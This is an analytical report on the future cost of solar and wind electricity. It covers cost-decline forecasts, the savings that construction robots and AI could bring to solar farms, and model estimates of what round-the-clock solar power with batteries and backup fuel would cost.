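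It makes more sense to start from IRENA's $44 and apply different rates of decline. The results below are in 2025 dollars per megawatt-hour and assume constant interest rates and sunshine.

| Assumption | 2030 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% a year, the long-run trend | 23 | 11 | 2 |
| 9% a year, Wright's law with 30% growth in capacity | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| 6% a year, the rate that joins $44 to the 2050 forecast | 32 | 22 | 9 |
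| Wright's law with yearly installations stuck at the 2025 level | 34 | 28 | 22 |

A tenth of today's cost is $4.40, and no row gets there by 2036, not even the long-run trend.

The last row shows what happens if markets fill up. The world added 511 gigawatts of solar in 2025, bringing the total to 2,393. Another eleven years at that pace would multiply the total by only 3.3, leaving fewer than two doublings for learning to lower costs. Growth is certain to slow at some point. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. With slower, more realistic growth, their median forecast for the cost of solar in 2050 rises from $8 to between $12 and $15, again in 2020 dollars. They consider that difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

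IRENA's own outlook is close to the third row. Dardour and colleagues project that the average solar farm will cost $407 per kilowatt in 2030 and $351 in 2035. At today's financing costs, that would mean electricity at about $23 per megawatt-hour by 2035. Most of the fall comes by 2030, after which the projected decline is only 3% a year. They call the projection indicative, not predictive.

The forecast is very uncertain. Baumgärtner and Farmer plot 50% and 90% ranges around it but don't give the numbers. They use Farmer and Lafond's error formula, so we can estimate the ranges roughly by assuming that the costs of whole plants are as unpredictable as those of panels have been. For 2036, with a central value of $22, the 50% range would be about $13 to $38 and the 90% range about $6 to $80. For 2050, with a central value of $8, the ranges would be about $3 to $20 and $1 to $73. These are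 probably too wide, because a plant's cost is spread over many parts whose costs don't all rise and fall together. Way and colleagues' range for 2050 was much narrower.

The same rough method gives about a 2% chance that solar electricity will cost $4.40 or less by 2036 if the underlying decline in cost is 6% a year, and about a 12% chance if the decline is 12% a year.

### The floor under wind

Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35, both in 2020 dollars. They expect this floor because turbines are only part of the cost of a wind farm. If turbines are half the cost and get 4% cheaper every year while the other costs stay the same, they will cost 64% less after 25 years, but the wind farm will cost only 32% less. Each further 4% cut then saves less, because turbines are a smaller share of the total.

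The level of this floor is an obvious problem, because the world average for new onshore wind was already $33 in 2025, or about $27 in 2020 dollars. Part of the explanation is again the simple average across countries, which was $112 for wind in 2022. IRENA also relies on the output that developers expect, while Baumgärtner and Farmer use the lower output that wind farms have actually produced. Without China, IRENA's average is $51, or about $42 in 2020 dollars, which is well above the floor.

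So the floor may be reasonable for a typical country, but it clearly isn't a floor for China. The prediction that wind costs will flatten out has better support. IRENA's world average has stayed between $33 and $34 for four years. China also shows why cheap turbines aren't enough. Turbines there sold for about $199 per kilowatt at the end of 2025, while a finished wind farm cost $789. (Chinese turbine contracts often exclude the tower, delivery and installation, so those costs are in the gap.)

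If solar follows anything like its forecast and wind doesn't, nearly free generation would have to come from solar.

### What could stop solar costs from falling

Solar could have its own cost floor. To become ten times cheaper, the example plant used earlier would have to be built for $70 per kilowatt, which is the current price of the cheapest panels in Europe before mounting or connection. In the countries for which Dardour and colleagues break down costs, installation alone averages $145 per kilowatt, and mounting, cables and other hardware average $196. A tenfold fall would therefore require every part to get several times cheaper. If installation stayed at its present cost, which is 18% of the total, a solar farm could become at most about 5.5 times cheaper, even if everything else were free.

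A solar farm needs glass, aluminium, steel and copper, and there is no reason to expect their prices to fall by 12% a year. Manufacturers can instead use less of them, most promisingly by getting more power from each square metre. The standard type of panel now converts about 24.4% of sunlight into electricity, so a kilowatt takes about 4.1 square metres. Cells that add a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, to ordinary silicon have reached a record 34.85%. At that efficiency, a kilowatt would take 2.9 square metres, with 30% less glass, framing, mounting and land. That saving equals only about three years of cost declines at 12% a year. The record is also for a cell, and manufacturers are still testing whether full-size panels last outdoors.

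Wages tend to rise as economies grow, so the labour cost of installation falls only if the work takes fewer hours. The same is true of maintenance. Dardour and colleagues report that maintenance costs several times as much in the United States as in the cheapest markets, and that labour costs are rising as plants age. Robots could lower these labour costs more than any improvement to the panels could.

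Solar developers don't seem to be running out of good sites. If they were, capacity factors would be falling, but those show no long-term trend. Land could still matter later if plants become much cheaper. If a megawatt of panels needs two hectares at $20,000 each, land costs $40 per kilowatt. That is 6% of the cost of today's average plant, but it would be more than half the cost of a plant at $70 per kilowatt.

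Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels entered the world market in large numbers. Higher Chinese prices could therefore interrupt the fall in costs for a few years without ending it. This supports Baumgärtner and Farmer's broader argument that China contributed only a small part of the total fall, but their figure of 0.05% is too low. They divide the factor of five they credit to Chinese manufacturers by the 10,000-fold fall since 1957. Because these factors multiply together, they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of five is about 17% of a 10,000-fold fall.

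These factors seem more likely to slow the decline in costs than to stop it at a particular price, and none looks like a hard limit in the next ten years.

### Sunshine and interest rates

The same panels produce electricity at very different costs in different countries. The levelised-cost formula multiplies and divides its parts, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log(cost) = log(investment) + log(capital charge + upkeep) − log(output)

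Baumgärtner and Farmer use this to work out how much each part contributes to the differences between countries. For solar in 2022, output per kilowatt, which depends mostly on sunshine, accounted for about half of the variation, and investment cost and the cost of capital for about a quarter each. For wind, the cost of capital was the largest part, at about 40%.

Unlike differences in sunshine, differences in building costs tend to fade as countries learn from one another. In the model, the gap between a country's balance-of-system cost and the world average shrinks by about 15% each year. Building a solar farm in the United States costs 77% more than the world average. If the whole premium faded at that rate, it would be about 12% after ten years, but Dardour and colleagues expect it still to be 38% in 2035. Their slower estimate seems more believable, because tariffs and permitting rules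 are political choices that don't go away as installers gain experience.

Financing costs have not converged in the same way. Dardour and colleagues estimate that a solar or wind project with a guaranteed buyer pays about 3% a year for capital, after inflation, in the United States or Australia and more than 10% in the riskiest economies. For a plant with the world-average building cost and output and a 25-year life, that gap raises the cost of electricity from $31 to $55 per megawatt-hour. Projects without long-term contracts also pay roughly twice as much for capital as those with them, according to BloombergNEF figures in the same survey.

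A rise in interest rates from 5% to 7% makes solar electricity about 18% more expensive, which cancels around 16 months of cost declines at 12% a year. But interest can't set a minimum cost as land or labour can, because interest charges shrink in proportion to the investment. A solar farm that cost $70 per kilowatt would produce electricity for about $3 per megawatt-hour at 3% interest, and for only about $6 at 10%.

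## How much could robots and AI cut the cost of building power plants?

Labour is one of the costs that could stop solar from getting cheaper. Robots could reduce it directly, but how much they could save depends on how large it is to begin with. *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the cost of the US government's benchmark solar farm for early 2024, a 100-megawatt plant whose panels turn to follow the sun. It cost $1,150 per kilowatt to build. The last two rows of the table are yearly costs, and the return to investors assumes the same 7% capital charge as the earlier example plant.

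| Part of the cost | $ per kilowatt | What automation could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 350 | Little, because machines already make them |
| Inverters | 30 | Little |
| Mounting, cables and other equipment | 330 | Some, through preassembly |
| Field labour | 240 | Most of it, in principle |
| Engineering, permits, grid connection, overhead and margin | 200 | Design and paperwork, but not fees or official decisions |
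| Upkeep, including land rent, property tax and insurance | 23 a year | Cleaning, inspection and repairs |
| Return to lenders and shareholders | about 35 a year | Very little directly |

Equipment makes up 62% of the investment, field labour 21% and everything else 17%. Dardour and colleagues found a very similar split across a range of countries.

The benchmark models the cost of a typical project rather than averaging actual costs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* puts the total for early 2025 at $1,120, so little had changed. Estimates from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie vary more. *US Solar Market Insight* (Davis, Leyva Martinez and colleagues, March 2026) gives $1,350 for a similar farm in late 2025. A later edition of the same series, SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), gives $1,060 for the second quarter of 2026, a difference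 larger than the entire labour cost. It reports the $1,060 as a 2% rise over the year, so the method must have changed between the two editions.

The investment bank Lazard leaves transmission, land, substation upgrades and permits out of its levelised costs because they vary too much by site for any benchmark to capture well, according to pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026). Automation does not reduce most of these costs.

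Labour costs have already fallen a long way without robots. Ramasamy and colleagues' figures show field labour falling from $790 per kilowatt in 2010 to $130 in 2021, partly because more efficient panels need less work per kilowatt. It then rose to $250 in 2023, though a new cost model introduced that year may explain part of the increase. If the older figures are comparable, robots that halved today's labour costs would return them to roughly their 2021 level.

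### What the robots have done so far

The most substantial results come from Maximo, a robot that the US utility AES developed to lift panels and fix them to their mountings. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that it finished installing 100 megawatts of panels in March 2026 at Bellefield, a one-gigawatt solar complex in California. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that four robots worked there alongside union technicians. Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, says to expect 400 to 500 panels a shift, about what one robot would place in eight hours at a panel a minute. Crews placed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. Together these figures imply two or three people per robot.

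These numbers all come from the company, and the 24 panels are a best case. AES has also advertised panel installation in half the time and at half the cost, and planned for Maximo to help build up to 5 gigawatts over three years. Maximo had installed nearly 10 megawatts when AES published that plan. The 100 megawatts at Bellefield are 2% of the 5-gigawatt target.

It would take only around 550 robots to place every panel in the 34.7 gigawatts of large solar farms that the United States added in 2025. This assumes each robot places 450 panels a shift for 250 shifts a year, or about 63 megawatts.

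But placing panels is only a small part of the labour. Maximo reports 180,000 installation cycles at Bellefield, which implies about 0.56 kilowatts per panel. If a worker costs $80 an hour including benefits and overheads (an illustrative figure), a manual crew placing 12.5 panels per person per hour costs about $11.50 per kilowatt. A crew using the robot costs $6. Before paying for the robot, that saves $5.50 per kilowatt, or about half a percent of the cost of the farm. Even if the people who deliver and unpack the panels tripled the manual cost, placing panels would be only about a seventh of the total labour cost of $240 per kilowatt.

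The rest goes on jobs such as levelling ground, driving piles, digging trenches, assembling the mountings and connecting cables. Each job needs its own machine, at least for now. Built Robotics, for instance, makes autonomous pile drivers. Hegeman warns that a contractor can't bring in ten robotics suppliers at once, because each one changes the site's planning, purchasing and daily routine, and he recommends starting with one.

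Terabase, another US company, automates more of the work. Its Terafab is a movable factory that joins panels to the steel tubes that hold them, so crews can install whole sections. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot* credits it with halving the time for this phase of construction, but that page is a success story rather than an independent trial. The first version had installed 40 megawatts by April 2026, according to pv magazine (2026).

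The second version of Terabase's system could install up to 20 megawatts a week per line if it ran continuously. Terabase had planned to deploy this version in the second half of 2025, but in April 2026 it had two units available and expected to have ten by the second quarter of 2027. The company says it is building the capacity to install up to 10 gigawatts a year. Ten lines installing 20 megawatts a week would reach about that total, but only if none stopped for weather, repairs or a move to the next site. *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the developer Matrix Renewables began using the new version on part of a 457-megawatt project in Texas.

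More companies entered the field in 2026:

- Gritt, a startup that sells robotic attachments for ordinary construction machines, raised $32 million and claims to place panels four times faster (Popa (2026), in *Gritt raises $32M for AI robots that bolt onto existing construction equipment*, covered the deal). It has since signed up two large contractors, Burns & McDonnell, as Ojha (2026), in *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction*, reports, and MasTec, according to Thibault (2026), in *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*.
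- Beijing Relu Robotics has a nine-ton robot at work on a large solar plant in Algeria, according to *AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction* (2026).
- A subsidiary of the Chinese panel maker Trinasolar launched its own installation robot in September, as Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026) reports.

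Most of the evidence on safety also comes from people promoting the machines. *Revolutionizing Solar Farm Construction*, from the industry group International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports no work accidents and no quality defects with Hyperflex, an automated assembly system that the utility EDP has used. It says only that the system "can help" achieve cost savings. Safety is still a good reason to want robots, since workers lift panels weighing 75 to 100 pounds overhead all day.

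Robots can install solar panels on a commercial site, probably with fewer workers. Nobody has yet published an independent measurement of how much cheaper they make a finished solar farm.

### Free labour on site

We assume the robots are perfect, so we don't have to predict how good they will be. The benchmark farm's electricity cost $48 per megawatt-hour. At a 7% capital charge and $23 of upkeep, that implies a sunny site where each kilowatt produces about 2.16 megawatt-hours a year. Each row of the table includes the changes from the row above.

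| Change | Investment, $ per kilowatt | Electricity, $ per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1,150 | 48 |
| Field labour is free | 910 | 40 |
| Engineering, permits, connection, overhead and margin cost half as much | 810 | 37 |
| Upkeep costs half as much | 810 | 32 |
| All of these, including upkeep, cost nothing | 710 | 23 |

If field labour were free, electricity would cost 16% less. Halving the other non-equipment costs of construction as well would bring the total saving to 23%, and also halving upkeep would bring it to 34%. Even if assembly, land, permits and maintenance all cost nothing, as in the last row, the cost would only halve, leaving it well above $4.80, a tenth of the benchmark.

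The official projections, which combine automation with preassembly, better panels and other improvements, are more modest. *Utility-Scale PV*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, projects that labour and non-panel hardware will cost 10% less by 2030 in its moderate scenario and 30% less in its advanced one. In the version that counts only research-driven improvements, its straight-line path to 2040 gives cuts of about 25% and 36% by 2036. Those cuts would reduce the benchmark investment by between 12% and 18%. The advanced scenario also assumes that cheap carbon fibre replaces steel and aluminium, so only part of its savings would come from robots.

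Buyers benefit from automation only if contractors pass on the savings. Contractors' overhead and margin on large US solar farms rose 35% in 2025, according to Davis and colleagues, because developers were paying extra to secure builders before tax-credit deadlines. In such a market, a contractor with robots could keep most of the savings as profit. But if contractors are scarce because there aren't enough workers, robots could also bring margins down, which might save buyers more than the reduction in wages.

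Labour isn't the main reason construction costs are high in the United States. With free field labour and half the other soft costs, the benchmark farm would still cost $810 per kilowatt, about 50% more than the $533 average for farms in China, which includes wages. Baumgärtner and Farmer put typical national balance-of-system costs in 2023 at $300 to $900 per kilowatt, in 2020 dollars. The benchmark farm's balance-of-system costs are towards the high end, at $800 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars. Matching the cheapest countries would save over $400 per kilowatt, compared with $240 from making field labour free.

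### Factories that already have few workers

Automation would save less in panel and battery factories, where machines already do most of the cutting, coating and assembly, and wages are a small part of the cost. The world price for panels was about $100 per kilowatt in 2024, according to NLR. If wages were a tenth of that (again, only an illustration), a factory without workers would save $10 per kilowatt, less than 1% of the cost of the benchmark farm.

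American developers were paying about $340 for the same kilowatt of panels. Trade barriers explain much of the difference, and China's panel glut explains some of the rest. A presidential proclamation has since raised those barriers, according to SEIA, with a 15% tariff on imported panels from 4 December 2026 and a minimum import price of around $380 per kilowatt. Even fully automating factories abroad couldn't bring the price of imported panels below that minimum.

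Batteries show a similar pattern. Adding 240 megawatt-hours of storage to the Department of Energy's 2025 benchmark farm raises its cost by $69 million, or about $290 per kilowatt-hour. That is about twice the world average for the year and more than four times the Chinese average. Neither the 25% tariff that the benchmark assumes on Chinese components nor the cost of factory labour is nearly enough to explain a fourfold gap.

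### AI in research, design and permits

AI may cut costs more by making solar panels more efficient than by installing them. In NLR's advanced scenario, panel efficiency rises from 21% in 2024 to 30% in 2050. Suppose AI brought the 30% panel forward to 2036, and panels, mountings and labour still cost the same per square metre. Their combined cost per kilowatt would fall by 30%, or about $275, which is 24% of the benchmark investment and more than eliminating the cost of field labour would save.

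The transition would also be very fast, because within ten years researchers would have to find the right materials, show that they last for decades outdoors and get factories to mass-produce them. AI can quickly search for candidate materials and design experiments, but researchers would still need some evidence of how a panel ages if it has to last 25 years. Accelerated tests provide evidence sooner but leave some uncertainty, and lenders charge more when they doubt a new product. Better battery materials face the same delay between the laboratory and the factory.

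The robots already use AI. Maximo used simulation to shorten development, and it trains its models on data from Bellefield so that its robots can adapt faster to other panels and mountings. Design software can also lay out a solar farm and compare thousands of arrangements. Better forecasts of sun and wind would help grid operators schedule backup plants but wouldn't make a solar farm cheaper to build.

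Permits are harder to speed up. AI can draft applications, check maps and summarise environmental surveys, which should cut some of the $200 per kilowatt of soft costs. But SEIA estimates that permitting problems affect about 30% of early-stage US solar projects, and it traces many of them to federal reviews and to agencies applying the rules inconsistently. It expects US installations to stay at about 44 gigawatts a year through 2031 despite rising demand, mainly because of delays in permits and grid connections. A developer who files an application in a day instead of a month still has to wait for an official to decide, and the queue may even get longer if every developer files faster.

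### If labour were free all the way back to the mine

Labor also accounts for much of the $710 equipment cost that remains in the last row of the worked example, because miners dig the ore, drivers move it and engineers maintain the smelters. Optimists argue that general-purpose robots could take over all of these jobs, so the price of equipment would fall along with the cost of installing it.

In Altman's scenario, people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots then run the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, to build more robots. This is a much stronger argument for large savings than faster panel installation. The machines that make solar panels are expensive partly because people built them, so savings at each stage would lower costs at the next, and costs could eventually fall far more than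 one would estimate from today's wage bills.

Some costs would remain even then:

- *Materials.* Rich ore deposits stay scarce however cheap the digging is, and their owners can charge for access.
- *Land.* The Department of Energy's benchmark farm covers 155 hectares, and cheaper robots don't create more land near power lines.
- *Permission.* Robots can build a farm only after someone has approved it.
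- *Time.* If a farm takes a year to build and the owner spends the money evenly, 5% interest adds about 2.5% to the cost. Building twice as fast saves about half of that.
- *The return to investors.* In the benchmark, this comes to $16 per megawatt-hour, twice as much as field labour.

The return that investors require might even rise. If they could earn 10% a year by building more robots, solar developers would have to offer a similar return. At 10% interest, the solar farm with no labour, soft costs or upkeep would produce electricity for $36 per megawatt-hour instead of $23, unless its equipment had also become much cheaper.

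For all this to matter by 2036, general-purpose robots would have to work reliably in mines, in factories and on construction sites within a few years. One early sign is that Bedrock Robotics' excavators now dig without an operator on US infrastructure projects (Obando 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). So far, small machines that repeat one task have done best in construction, though Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, thinks this is beginning to change.

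The number of robots would also have to grow quickly. If there were a million capable robots at the end of 2028 and their number doubled every year, there would be 64 million at the end of 2034. Each could work around the clock, or about as many hours as four people, so together they could replace roughly 270 million workers. That would be enough to transform heavy industry, but it requires six doublings in a row, and building solar plants would have to compete with every other use for the robots.

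Metal prices might take longer to fall than mining costs. As long as demand for copper is growing, its price has to cover the costs of the most expensive mines that buyers still need. The first automated mines would therefore earn large profits without making copper much cheaper. Prices would fall only once automated mines could replace most of the old ones, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Automating existing mines would be much faster, and is probably the only way robots could lower metal prices much by 2036.

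In an optimistic scenario, equipment, upkeep and soft costs halve by the mid-2030s and field labour becomes free. The benchmark farm would then produce electricity for about $20 per megawatt-hour, a fall of nearly 60%. To reach $4.80 at the same capital charge, the whole farm would have to cost less than $150 per kilowatt and need no upkeep. Developers usually order equipment a year or more before a farm opens, so those prices would have to be available by about 2034.

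## What does it cost to supply solar power day and night?

New solar farms produced electricity for an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, but only while the sun shone. Most customers also want power in the evening, at night and in cloudy weeks. Supplying firm power, meaning electricity available whenever people want it, requires extra equipment and wastes some of the output. The system cost is the total cost of generation, storage and backup divided by the electricity customers use, so it also accounts for wasted output.

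### Batteries, spare panels and backup fuel

A solar supplier has three main ways to fill gaps in solar output. Batteries save midday output for the night. Installing extra panels, known as overbuilding, keeps supply up on dull days but produces a surplus on bright ones. A generator burning stored fuel can take over when the panels and batteries can't meet demand.

Extra solar panels alone can't supply power day and night. *Harnessing the Sun*, an online atlas from 2026, models a customer who uses the same amount of power every hour. Even with a twenty-fold overbuild, panels without batteries supply at most about 47% of that demand anywhere on Earth.

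*24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) models a 100-megawatt solar farm in Las Vegas that has to deliver its yearly output at a constant rate. With batteries alone, the farm could meet 80% of this constant demand for just under $80 per megawatt-hour, but meeting more than about 86% would be prohibitively expensive.

Combining batteries with extra panels works better. With 592 megawatt-hours of batteries and 62 megawatts of extra panels, the farm meets 95% of demand for $113 per megawatt-hour. The original farm accounts for $44 of that, the batteries for $40 and the extra panels for $29. Over the year, the enlarged farm produces 62% more electricity than its customer needs, so about 41% of its output goes unused or is lost in the batteries.

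The last few per cent of supply cost the most because the equipment that provides them is idle most of the time. Suppose a battery costs $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, the world average for 2025, and its owner pays 10% of that each year for capital and upkeep. If the battery empties every night, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers 365 kilowatt-hours a year, and storage costs $38 per megawatt-hour. Capacity used on only five very dull days a year costs $2,800 per megawatt-hour delivered. Capacity that stores summer solar power for the winter is used once a year and costs $14,000 per megawatt-hour.

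Northern winters are therefore a much bigger problem for solar power than nights are. In the tropics, output varies mostly between day and night, and *Harnessing the Sun* finds that solar with batteries can meet 95–99% of steady demand there without major difficulty. In a typical region, going from 95% to 99% adds about $15 per megawatt-hour, and in harder regions $30 or more. Going from 99% to 100% can cost three or four times as much again. No single power plant meets a 100% standard, since even nuclear and coal plants are typically available only 80–90% of the time.

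Wind can reduce the need for storage because it often blows when sunlight is weak. At a windy site in Namibia, Dardour and colleagues found that meeting 95% of demand cost $95 per megawatt-hour with extra turbines and batteries. Adding solar panels instead of extra turbines lowered the cost to $60.

### The RethinkX model

In the RethinkX report *Rethinking Energy 2020-2030*, Dorr and Seba (2020) argued that solar, wind and batteries could supply all of a region's electricity by 2030 without backup fuel. They used hourly data on demand and on solar and wind output for California, Texas and New England from July 2017 to June 2019. They scaled up solar and wind by different amounts, calculated how much storage each combination needed to meet demand in every hour, and looked for the cheapest combination.

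As a region adds solar panels, the total cost of supplying power day and night first falls and then rises. With few panels, the region needs weeks of storage, which is very expensive. Adding panels quickly reduces the storage needed at first, but eventually the extra panels cost more than they save. The cheapest systems had roughly four to five times as much generating capacity as peak demand, and enough batteries to cover 37 to 89 hours of average demand.

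| Cheapest system in 2030 | California | Texas | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, gigawatts | 213 | 362 | 87 |
| Wind, gigawatts | 25 | 40 | 27 |
| Capacity as a multiple of peak demand | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Batteries, hours of average demand | 37 | 49 | 89 |
| Surplus as a share of yearly demand | 109% | 122% | 50% |
| Cost if the surplus goes to waste, cents per kilowatt-hour | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
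| Cost if customers use half the surplus | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

Dorr and Seba's best-known figure, under 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the United States as a whole, assumes that the surplus electricity is used, as in the last row. The system costs the same to build either way, but using the surplus spreads the yearly cost over more electricity. If nobody uses the surplus, electricity costs more than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in all three regions.

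Dorr and Seba call the surplus "super power". In California and Texas, some is available on 93% of days but in only about 30% of hours. Spending 20% more on California's system raises the surplus from 309 to 592 terawatt-hours a year, partly because the extra panels allow a smaller battery. That is an increase of 92% (misstated in one passage as over 190%). On their figures, the additional surplus costs about $7 per megawatt-hour, which is close to nearly free for a buyer who can shut down whenever the surplus runs out.

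### How its cost assumptions have fared

Dorr and Seba assumed that between 2020 and 2030 the cost of building solar would fall by about 70% (12% a year), onshore wind by 40% (5.5% a year) and batteries by 80% (15% a year). They don't give yearly prices, but their spending figures for Texas and New England imply averages over the decade of about $312 per kilowatt for solar and $33 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. Working back from such averages, using their assumed growth rates, gives the approximate prices they expected for 2025. The table compares those prices, in 2025 dollars, with the actual costs given earlier.

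| | RethinkX's path for 2025 | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, $ per kilowatt | 550 | 667 | 533 | 1,180 |
| Onshore wind farm, $ per kilowatt | 1,250 | 976 | 789 | 1,668 |
| Batteries, $ per kilowatt-hour | 70 | 140 | below 70 | about 290 |

Dorr and Seba's cost assumptions for solar, wind and batteries have all held up in China. The one for batteries held up even though it covered only the battery packs, while the actual figures include installation and the rest of the system. World average costs are about 20% higher than they assumed for solar and twice as high for batteries, but lower for wind. In the United States, the country they modelled, solar costs more than twice as much as they assumed and batteries about four times as much.

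These differences have a large effect on the price of firm power. Dorr and Seba's figures for California imply that customers pay about 7.7% of the investment each year. At that rate, electricity from the same system would cost about $53 per megawatt-hour if it were built at 2025 Chinese prices, $83 at world average prices and $160 at American prices. Their forecast of 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour is about $38 per megawatt-hour in 2025 dollars. The estimates at 2025 prices are a little too high, since a planner facing those prices would choose a different mix with fewer batteries.

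To reach the prices RethinkX forecast for 2030, world solar costs would need to fall by about 15% a year and battery costs by about 26% a year over the remaining five years. Battery costs might fall that fast, since Dardour and Zamora report a fall of close to 30% in 2025 alone. Solar costs probably won't fall fast enough, since IRENA projects $407 per kilowatt in 2030, compared with the roughly $290 that Dorr and Seba's path implies.

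The model also leaves out several costs:

- *Power lines.* It excludes grid connections, transmission and distribution, which Dorr and Seba thought too hard to estimate without detailed modelling.
- *Bad years.* Two years of weather may not include the worst winter a region will face in twenty, and that winter determines how much equipment a system without backup needs.
- *Ageing.* It assumes that batteries last 20 years, though Dorr and Seba acknowledge that their lifetimes are uncertain.
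- *New demand.* It uses demand from 2017–19. If people switch to electric heating, demand will rise most in winter, when solar output is lowest.

Other omissions make the cost estimate too high. Dorr and Seba exclude imports, hydropower, existing gas plants, rooftop solar and customers' ability to shift when they use power, even though California and New England both import about a quarter of their electricity. They describe the result as a limit scenario rather than a forecast, and expect real systems to cost less.

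They were less cautious about gas, writing that no new investment in gas power was rational from 2020 and that natural gas would begin to collapse in the mid-2020s. But buyers now wait five to seven years for many gas turbine models, according to S&P Global figures that Dardour and colleagues cite.

### Brown's model

Supplying solar power day and night is much easier with some backup fuel. *Solar and batteries can power the world* (Brown, 2026) models 9,196 one-degree squares of latitude and longitude, where 99.9% of people live. For each square, it uses hourly weather from 2011 to find the cheapest combination of solar panels and batteries that could meet 90% of a constant demand, with a generator supplying the other 10%.

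At the costs assumed for 2030, this gives 80% of the world's population electricity for less than €80 per megawatt-hour, including backup. Brown's prices are in 2020 euros, so €80 is about $110 in 2025 dollars. The more expensive places are all far north, where weak winter sunshine raises the cost of backup and adding wind helps most. But 90% of people live within 45 degrees of the equator.

Covering the last few per cent of demand is difficult in the northern regions when solar and batteries have to supply 95% or 99% of electricity. With Brown's 2050 costs, though, 93% of the world's population could get 95% of their electricity from solar and batteries for less than €80 per megawatt-hour. At a 90% share, 86% of people could get it for less than €60 per megawatt-hour, or about $83 in 2025 dollars.

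His main inputs come from the Danish Energy Agency:

| In 2020 euros | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, € per kilowatt | 384 | 293 |
| Batteries, € per kilowatt-hour | 157 | 83 |
| Battery inverter, € per kilowatt | 177 | 66 |

Brown also assumes that capital costs 5% a year. His battery prices, about €201 per kilowatt-hour in 2030 and €100 in 2050 for a four-hour battery with its inverter, now look far too high. In 2025 dollars, these are about $280 and $140, and the world average had already reached his 2050 price by 2025. His 2050 solar price is close to IRENA's projection for 2030. His 2050 results may therefore be a better guide to the early 2030s than his 2030 results.

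Brown calculates the cost of backup separately, because it is the most uncertain part. He assumes that the system has enough generators to meet the whole demand, since on the worst day they may have to. Each megawatt costs €1 million to build. The owner pays 7.1% of that a year for capital and 3% for upkeep, and spreads the cost over 8,760 hours:

€1,000,000 × (0.071 + 0.03) ÷ 8,760 = €11.5 per megawatt-hour

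Fuel costs €30 per megawatt-hour of heat, and the generator turns half of the heat into electricity, so each megawatt-hour it produces uses €60 of fuel. If the generator supplies x per cent of demand, the whole backup costs

11.5 + 0.6x euros per megawatt-hour of total demand.

Backup costs €17.5 if generators supply 10% of the electricity, €14.5 if they supply 5% and €12.1 if they supply 1%. Running the generators all year would cost €71.5, which is more than the combined system costs in most places. If fuel doubled in price, the cost of all-fuel power would rise to €131.5, but backup for a system with 90% solar and batteries would rise only to €23.5. The combined system therefore protects customers from much of the effect of a fuel shock, even though it still burns some fuel.

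Getting 95% of the power from solar and burning fuel for the rest is cheaper than pushing solar to 99%, unless fuel becomes four or five times as expensive. By the formula, cutting the fuel share from 5% to 1% saves €2.4 (about $3) per megawatt-hour, but the extra panels and batteries would cost about $15, according to the estimate in *Harnessing the Sun*. Brown suggests using fossil fuels for the last 5% at first, then long-duration storage or synthetic fuels that are easy to store.

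But backup also limits how cheap firm power can get. Even if panels and batteries were free, Brown's system with 10% fuel would cost €17.5 per megawatt-hour, or about $24. Using existing gas plants, which their owners have already paid to build, could cut that to about €9.4 for upkeep and fuel.

### Round-the-clock solar in sunny places

A report by the British energy think tank Ember, *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), estimates that 5 kilowatts of panels and a 17-kilowatt-hour battery can supply a steady kilowatt for 24 hours on an average day in Las Vegas. To allow for cloudy days, the report then models 12 cities with 6 kilowatts of panels and the same battery for each kilowatt of demand. Using average weather for 2005–23, it finds that this larger system, without any backup, would cover 99% of a constant supply in Muscat, 97% in Las Vegas and 62% in Birmingham,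 England.

The Las Vegas supply would cost $104 per megawatt-hour, 22% less than a year earlier. This assumes world average equipment prices for 2024, including $165 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*. In Birmingham, the same equipment at the same price would supply power for about $163 per megawatt-hour, and the city would still need another source for 38% of its supply.

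A smaller system would be much cheaper. Volts' *Solar+storage is so much farther along*, an interview with two of Ember's researchers, puts the cost in Las Vegas at $65 per megawatt-hour for 60% of supply. If this price and the $104 price for 97% are both averages over the electricity delivered, going from 60% to 97% costs about $167 for each additional megawatt-hour.

Dardour and colleagues estimate that the 2025 cost of providing 95% of a steady supply from solar and batteries is $54 per megawatt-hour at a site in northern China, $65 to $82 at sunny sites in Brazil, India, South Africa and Australia, and $113 in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas figure is higher because American projects pay more for financing, permits and grid connections. The researchers used only one year of weather for each site, and recommend testing any real project against several years.

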